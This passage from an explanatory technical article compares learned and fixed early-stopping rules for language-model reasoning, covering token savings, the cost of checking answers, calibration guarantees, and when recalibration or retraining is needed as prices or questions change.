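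On average, the learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens and the fixed limit saved 20.5%, but the difference between them varied widely. When at most 5% of questions could be lost, the fixed limit saved 33.6% of tokens for Qwen3-32B on grade-school arithmetic, and the learned rule saved 17.0 percentage points more. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, the learned rule saved 14.3 points less than the fixed limit. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%.

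Part of the reason is that checking for a provisional answer also uses tokens. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B reasons for 1,060 tokens about two people's ages and has the right answer after 512. A rule that checks at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and then stops saves 269 output tokens. If the server can't keep earlier text in memory, it has to read the reasoning again for each check and each time the model resumes, for a total of 3,328 input tokens. Stopping early then saves money only if an input token costs less than about 8% as much as an output token.

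Dong and colleagues therefore test both methods on a sample of the questions the system will face, and use whichever meets the limit at the lower cost. At the three input prices they tried, this choice saved at most 4.0 points less than the better method on every task but one. On that task, which had only 99 calibration questions, it saved up to 11.6 points less. Always using the learned rule saved up to 27.4 points less than the better method.

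The guarantees in these three studies limit different things:

| Study | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Average cost of recovery | Share of problems solved |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong answers at the upper threshold, and giving up too soon at the lower one | Errors after reasoning to the end |
| Dong and colleagues | Share of questions lost by stopping early | Errors that full reasoning would also make |

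All three assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

### When prices or questions change

Training can change how a model reasons, whereas a threshold only determines where to cut off reasoning the model would have produced anyway. Interrupting DeepSeek-R1-7B halfway through its reasoning lost about a quarter of its correct answers, whereas DLER's training removed more than two thirds of the model's tokens without lowering its average accuracy. Stopping at the right moment works better than always stopping halfway, but it can't teach the model a shorter method. It also can't restore an ability that training has removed, such as answering questions the model has learned to refuse.

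If the compute price changes, a threshold is much easier to adjust than a trained model. With He and colleagues' method, the developer only looks up a new μ in a stored table. With a model trained at one compute price, the developer must train again, and risk collapse again, or keep several models trained at different prices. Changing λ is as simple as looking up a new μ if the model reports calibrated confidence, because it only moves the answer threshold. This favours training the model to report its confidence, as Che and colleagues propose, and applying the error penalty afterwards.

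Changing the questions affects both approaches. Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark and used them on another, and the rules exceeded the 5% limit on lost questions in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the loss below the limit every time. A model trained with fixed constants has no such limit, so its developer has to measure accuracy and compute use on the new questions to discover a problem.

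Recalibration needs questions with known answers, and when there are few of them, the rule has to be set cautiously. An exact binomial test can show with 95% confidence that a rule loses fewer than 5% of questions only if it loses at most one of 99, or about 38 of 1,000. Retraining usually takes far more data, but some changes require it. CodeRescue's developers could respond to a higher price for GPT-5.4 by recalculating their table of costs. But if they replaced GPT-5.4 with a model that solved different problems, the router's scores would be out of date, and they would have to run all three actions on a new set of failures and retrain the router.
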